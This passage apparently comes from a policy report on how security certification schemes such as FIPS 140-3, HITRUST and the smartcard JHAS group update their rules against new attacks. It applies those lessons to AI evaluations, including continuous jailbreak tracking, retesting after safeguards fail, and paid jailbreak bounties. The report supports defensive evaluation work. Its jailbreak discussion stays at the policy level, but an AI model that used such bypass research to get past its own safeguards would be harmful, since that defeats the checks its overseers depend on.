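A group like JHAS can add an attack without waiting for a new edition of the standard, but the industry that supplies its experts gains some influence over the ratings. A better list of attacks also does little when laboratories overlook a familiar kind of flaw, as they did about 80 times with EUCLEAK.

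In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) proposed something similar for AI. They wanted MITRE or the Frontier Model Forum to expand ATLAS to cover both attacks on AI models and attacks that use them. They also suggested limiting public access to the expanded version, since a full description could help criminals. For AI's effects on the most vulnerable parts of national infrastructure, they proposed a new assessment at least every one to two years. That now looks slow, because at the growth rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the hacking tasks that models can complete become about 35 times longer in two years.

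A JHAS-like group would work in AI only if rival companies showed each other jailbreaks that still worked on their own models, and regulators or auditors made testers use the group's list of attacks. The group would also need to act within days, because a new model's safeguards can fail that quickly.

Scheduled revisions are easier to organise. MITRE publishes two versions of ATT&CK a year, so a technique it has accepted should appear within about six months. The schedule doesn't help if the editors accept only attacks that have already happened, and a revision can come out on time without changing anything important. The AI Underwriting Company already revises its AI standard every quarter, but no company has to use it.

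Threat-led tests skip drafting and transition. It is less clear that the intelligence changes the results, because the British testers mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses. AI evaluators sometimes get only days with a model before its release, so they couldn't spend ten weeks on research first, as the banks' providers do. Instead, somebody would have to track jailbreaks and the abilities of open models continuously, and AI companies would have to share what they know about misuse of their models.

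### HITRUST's regular reviews

HITRUST, an American company that certifies organisations' security programmes, regularly checks its requirements against threat data. Its reviewers match reports of attacks to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS. They then look up the countermeasures MITRE lists for each technique and check whether HITRUST's requirements include them. For phishing, for example, MITRE lists staff training, and HITRUST has several requirements on training. HITRUST uses the results to help decide what goes into its two one-year certificates, e1 and i1. The i1 is also the basis for a two-year certificate, the r2.

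For the second quarter of 2026, HITRUST (2026) reviewed 4,926 articles about threats, 435,141 indicators of attack techniques and 144 reported breaches. It concluded that the e1 requirements covered 98.59% of attackers' techniques and that the i1 and r2 requirements covered all of them.

The review doesn't name any requirement that HITRUST added, dropped or changed. Changes may not have been needed, since phishing was still the most common technique. The review is evidence that HITRUST checks its requirements regularly, but not that updating them prevents attacks. "Coverage" also seems to mean only that a matching requirement exists, and an employee who is trained every year can still be tricked into giving away a password by a convincing email.

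HITRUST (2025) also reported that 0.59% of certified organisations had an incident in 2024, down from 0.64% in 2023. The 2023 figure covered only r2 certificates, whereas the 2024 figure covered all three types. HITRUST's more recent *AI is Accelerating Threats. Assurance has to Keep Up* reports a breach-free rate of 99.62%.

All these figures come from HITRUST, which uses them to sell certificates. It gives no comparison group, and organisations that pay for certification may have had better security to begin with. Even if certification does prevent breaches, the figures don't measure how much of the benefit comes from updating. HITRUST could investigate this by comparing customers assessed shortly before and shortly after a new requirement took effect.

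HITRUST also offers a certificate for AI systems and claims that it covers over 97% of attackers' techniques. That certificate is about protecting a deployed system, for instance by filtering what users type, and doesn't measure a model's dangerous capabilities. To use HITRUST's method for safeguards, evaluators would need reports of real jailbreaks and misuse as detailed as the breach reports HITRUST collects.

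### The 90-month example again

In the earlier example, some valid certificates still didn't cover an attack 90 months after it was demonstrated in January 2020. Cutting the validity period of certificates from five years to two would reduce the lag to 54 months (6 + 12 + 12 + 24), but laboratories would have to retest products even if nothing relevant had changed.

Expiry dates alone work poorly for AI models because a new bypass can make an evaluation result wrong within days. They are still worth having in case nobody notices a change.

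Reassessment can do much better. Suppose the experts again take six months to accept the attack, and laboratories then re-examine every affected product within another six months:

6 + 6 = 12 months

The last certificate that ignored the attack would end in January 2021 instead of July 2027. Drafting and transition drop out because the laboratories don't wait for the formal text. For this to happen:

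- The experts must give laboratories usable instructions as soon as they accept the attack.
- Laboratories must also try it in evaluations already under way, or they will keep producing certificates that ignore it.
- The authority must know which products are affected, including those built on a certified component.
- Someone other than the certificate holder must be able to order a reassessment, and someone must pay for it.
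- A certificate must lapse if its product hasn't passed within the six months.
- The laboratories and the authority must have enough staff.

The EUCC doesn't meet several of these conditions. For example, it lets evaluations already under way finish under the old rules and requires few reassessments.

Staffing could be the hardest condition to meet. The US and Canadian programme that validates encryption products has over 1,000 active certificates, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a presentation from the testing company Lightship Security, estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. If an attack affected every product, each person would have to review more than 65 of them in six months, or two to three a week, on top of their normal work. The workload would be much more manageable if the attack affected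 only one chip library.

A hosted AI model is better suited to quick reassessment. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new, tested filter 19 days after suspending it. To make this routine, companies would have to keep every version in use available for testing, and evaluators would need their tests and computing budgets ready. An outside body would also need the power to order a retest and to restrict the model if the company missed the deadline. Anyone can retest a model whose weights have been released, but it can't be withdrawn if it fails.

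### How the United States retired FIPS 140-2

The largest recent example of forced retirement is the move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3, two editions of the US standard for cryptographic modules, which are hardware or software that performs encryption. When US federal agencies are required to encrypt data, they must use validated modules, and NIST treats data encrypted by anything else as unprotected.

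| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Discussion of FIPS 140-3 begins |
| 22 March 2019 | The US Secretary of Commerce approves it |
| 22 September 2020 | NIST starts accepting test reports under it |
| 1 April 2022 | NIST stops accepting FIPS 140-2 submissions for new certificates |
| December 2022 | First FIPS 140-3 certificates |
| 21 September 2026 | Remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates move to a "historical" list |

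The move to FIPS 140-3 took about 21 years. Reaching an approved text took roughly 14 of those years, and another seven and a half passed before the old certificates were retired. Intertek's *FIPS 140-3 Signed...Now What?* (2019) gives the start of the discussion, and atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022) reports the first certificates.

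FIPS 140-3 changed little despite the long wait for it. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes "few major technical requirement changes", and the new edition takes its requirements from an international standard published in 2012.

One important change requires laboratories to test countermeasures against side-channel attacks. Saarinen's *Applicability of ISO Standard Side-Channel Leakage Tests to NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that an ISO standard was expected to supply the test methods at the two highest levels. Smartcard laboratories had been doing such tests for years. The requirement also doesn't apply to every module. NIST marks it as not applicable on the certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, and that certificate runs until November 2031.

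The programme already had a "significant backlog" in September 2020, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020). NIST expected the queue to grow because it also needed its staff to write the new rules. Figures in Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, apparently for October 2023 to May 2024, show the wait for a FIPS 140-3 validation rising from 647 to 728 days. The wait under the old edition stayed at around 400 days.

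In June 2024 NIST began issuing interim certificates, which last two years instead of five, for modules that had been waiting since before 2024. NIST reported that this greatly increased the number of modules it processed, but Lawlor thought it hadn't shortened waiting times much.

By early 2026 the backlog had fallen from nearly two years to about six months, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The 30 most recent validations still took an average of 348 days. NIST's programme manager said the progress had come despite staff losses. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) contained 181 modules on 30 November.

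NIST didn't revoke the old certificates at the September deadline. Agencies can keep using the modules, now classed as historical, in existing systems but can't choose them for new ones. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) discusses what this means for procurement.

Many suppliers weren't ready. In July, 285 modules were in review and another 234 were still in laboratories, according to FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use. It gave cloud companies three options:

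- switch to a module that already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate
- keep the historical module and record it as an open vulnerability
- switch early to a new module that is still waiting for its certificate, and record that as an open vulnerability

FedRAMP refused to advise on which to choose.

Forced retirement had some effect here, because the old certificates could no longer be used to support new systems after a date announced years in advance. But NIST chose which certificates to retire by the edition of the standard they were issued under, not by weaknesses found in particular modules. The American Common Criteria scheme was more selective in 2016, when it archived products that relied on two outdated ways of generating random numbers.

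A slow scheme can also hold back new protections. Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that in April 2025 the widely used encryption library OpenSSL added two methods designed to resist quantum computers. The validated version arrived in November 2026, about 19 months later. By December, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either method. Customers who needed validated encryption had to wait for protection that ordinary browsers already offered.

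A new edition doesn't help with parts that nobody examines, either. Several validated modules depend on U-Boot, a program that starts a device and can check whether its software is genuine. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* reports that researchers at the security company Binarly found flaws in how U-Boot handles files around that check. Its author, Hurst, advises Binarly. The flaws were outside the cryptography, in code that validation may not cover.

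AI evaluators could retire results in the same way, for example if they found that an old test had used far too small a token budget. They would need a public register showing which results no longer counted, and a replacement test ready. OpenAI came close when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the old scores remain in earlier announcements.

### Paying outsiders to find flaws

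Outside researchers, not certification laboratories, announced ROCA, Minerva, TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK. These cases are good evidence that outsiders find vulnerabilities that laboratories miss. They are weaker evidence that rewards help, because none of them shows that a prize from a certification scheme led to the discovery.

A company can also publicly invite attacks. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) concerns a public challenge to attack the encryption on a microcontroller that has no security certificate. According to its introduction, affordable tools such as the ChipWhisperer, a small device for measuring power use, have made this kind of attack accessible to people with limited resources. A scheme could run similar challenges for certified chips, though a successful attack would embarrass it.

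If a reward leads to an earlier public demonstration of an attack, the update lag also starts earlier. Experts hear of the attack sooner and get a working example, which should shorten the time they take to recognize the threat. Criminals also have less time to use the flaw before others know about it.

The prize has to be large enough to compete with the exploit market and to justify work as long as Roche's on EUCLEAK. Small prizes will mostly attract people looking for easy flaws. Prizes can also fail if the company paying them excludes important parts of the product from the competition or buys the finder's silence.

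AI companies already pay for jailbreaks, and the online contest against published AI defences showed how useful this can be. For such rewards to keep official evaluations current, companies would have to share the findings with outside evaluators. Finders would need legal protection and a promise that they wouldn't lose their accounts. Companies could also pay people who get a model to do more than the official tests found, but this would need care because the winning method might itself be dangerous.

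### How much stronger should the test attacker be?

Evaluators can also test against a stronger attacker than anyone expects today. This doesn't shorten the update lag, but a product that passes is more likely to resist attackers until the threat model is updated.

The hypothetical payment chip had 32 points, against a threshold of 31. Modest AI help lowered the attack's score by 5 points and strong help by 10, so a chip would need 36 points today to still reach the 31-point threshold with modest help, and 41 with strong help.

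For attacks that depend on computing, the margin follows from the rate at which costs fall. If the cost falls by a factor of g every year, an attacker with the same money can buy g times as much after one year and g × g times as much after two. For a result to stay valid for t years:

test budget = today's attacker budget × g^t

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The table compares that rate with two slower ones.

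| Yearly fall in cost | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 4-fold | 1.4 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 13-fold | 1.9 | 13 | 169 | about 371,000 |

Suppose an attacker can spend $1,000 on computing today. At the 13-fold rate, a test meant to last two years would need a budget of $169,000, and one meant to last five years would need about $371 million. No evaluator will spend that much on one test, but a test repeated every three months needs only about twice the attacker's budget.

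Evaluators can also start with the testing budget they can afford and calculate how long a result should stay valid. AISI has tested models with 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task, a 20-fold difference. If attackers can afford the smaller amount today and the amount they can afford grows at the 13-fold annual rate, a reassuring result with the larger amount should stay valid for about 14 months.

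These calculations assume that attackers' budgets stay constant, that costs keep falling at the same rate, and that computing is the only cost of an attack. They also assume that spending more on today's model is equivalent to using a better model later.

The real margin may be far smaller. Epoch AI measured benchmark scores, not attacks, and costs may not fall as quickly for long tasks against systems that people are actively defending. The cost on Zero Energy fell 2.5-fold in under five months. If that rate continued, the cost would fall at least ninefold in a year, though one pair of models can't establish a trend. Small differences in the rate matter a lot over five years, as the table shows.

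An attack's other costs also limit how much cheaper it can become. If an attack costs $10,000 today, with $6,000 for computing and $4,000 for equipment, then after two years at the 13-fold rate the computing costs only about $36, but the equipment still costs $4,000. The whole attack is about 2.5 times cheaper, even though computing costs have fallen 169-fold. Attacking a chip on a laboratory bench is closer to this example than attacking an online service.

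The last assumption could make the margin too small. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded. Nobody knows whether any budget would have let the older model succeed. Evaluators should therefore use a margin to cover falling prices and retest whenever a much better model appears.

### The case for changing less often

Vendors, buyers and laboratories all have good reasons to want stable rules, including cost. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a FIPS 140-3 certificate can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. At $200,000, a company would pay $40,000 a year if the certificate lasted five years, but $100,000 a year if it had to repeat the whole process every two years. On a two-year cycle, a new validation also might not be finished before the old one expired. A large company can spread the cost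 over many sales, but a small one might have to leave the market.

Frequent changes also make results hard to compare. If a model scores 60% on this year's test and its predecessor scored 50% on last year's, the model may have improved or the test may have got easier. HITRUST's incident rates are also hard to compare because the group they cover changed.

Laboratories and authorities may not keep up with frequent rule changes. While NIST was introducing FIPS 140-3, the people reviewing products also had to prepare the new rules, and the queue of products awaiting review grew. A scheme that revised its rules every year could always be in transition. Lawlor lists programme changes among the pitfalls for companies seeking validation.

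Haste can also lower the quality of testing, as it did in Anthropic's early assessments. A careful test with last year's attacks may be more informative than a poorly run test with the newest ones. Lawlor reported plans at NIST to shorten the queue through more focused reviews of some simpler modules. This may be a sensible use of limited staff, but a narrower review can miss more.

These objections are strongest against changing everything at once. A scheme can keep its main requirements stable and put the attacks, points and test methods in an annex that experts revise often, as the smartcard scheme does with the JHAS documents. NIST does something similar by issuing guidance between editions. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) lists new guidance from 20 November on random number generation and environmental testing, with the standard unchanged. But moving a requirement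 into an annex or guidance doesn't spare vendors the work of meeting it. Lawlor expects NIST's guidance to act as "de facto additional constraints".

A scheme can limit the cost by retesting only the parts of products that a new attack affects. It can also let companies share results. For example, vendors can get a certificate in their own name for the unchanged OpenSSL module without repeating the tests. HITRUST similarly argues for keeping requirements relevant to current threats rather than "endless reassessment". HITRUST has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the cost of repeatedly testing everything makes it reasonable.

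To keep results comparable, evaluators can run the old and new tests on the same models for one round. If a model scores 50% on the old test and 40% on the new one, readers can see how much harder the new test is for that model. Running both tests costs more for that round, and the comparison stops working once models get nearly everything right on the old test.

Automation may help with the queues. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Kent, Fussell and colleagues) describes a NIST project to speed up validation, after reviewers had struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. NIST wants validation to take days, but it still takes far longer. Automated checks are also better at confirming that a module follows known rules than at finding a new attack. AI evaluators could run automated tests every week and save slower, expert-led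 testing for major new models or serious new attacks.
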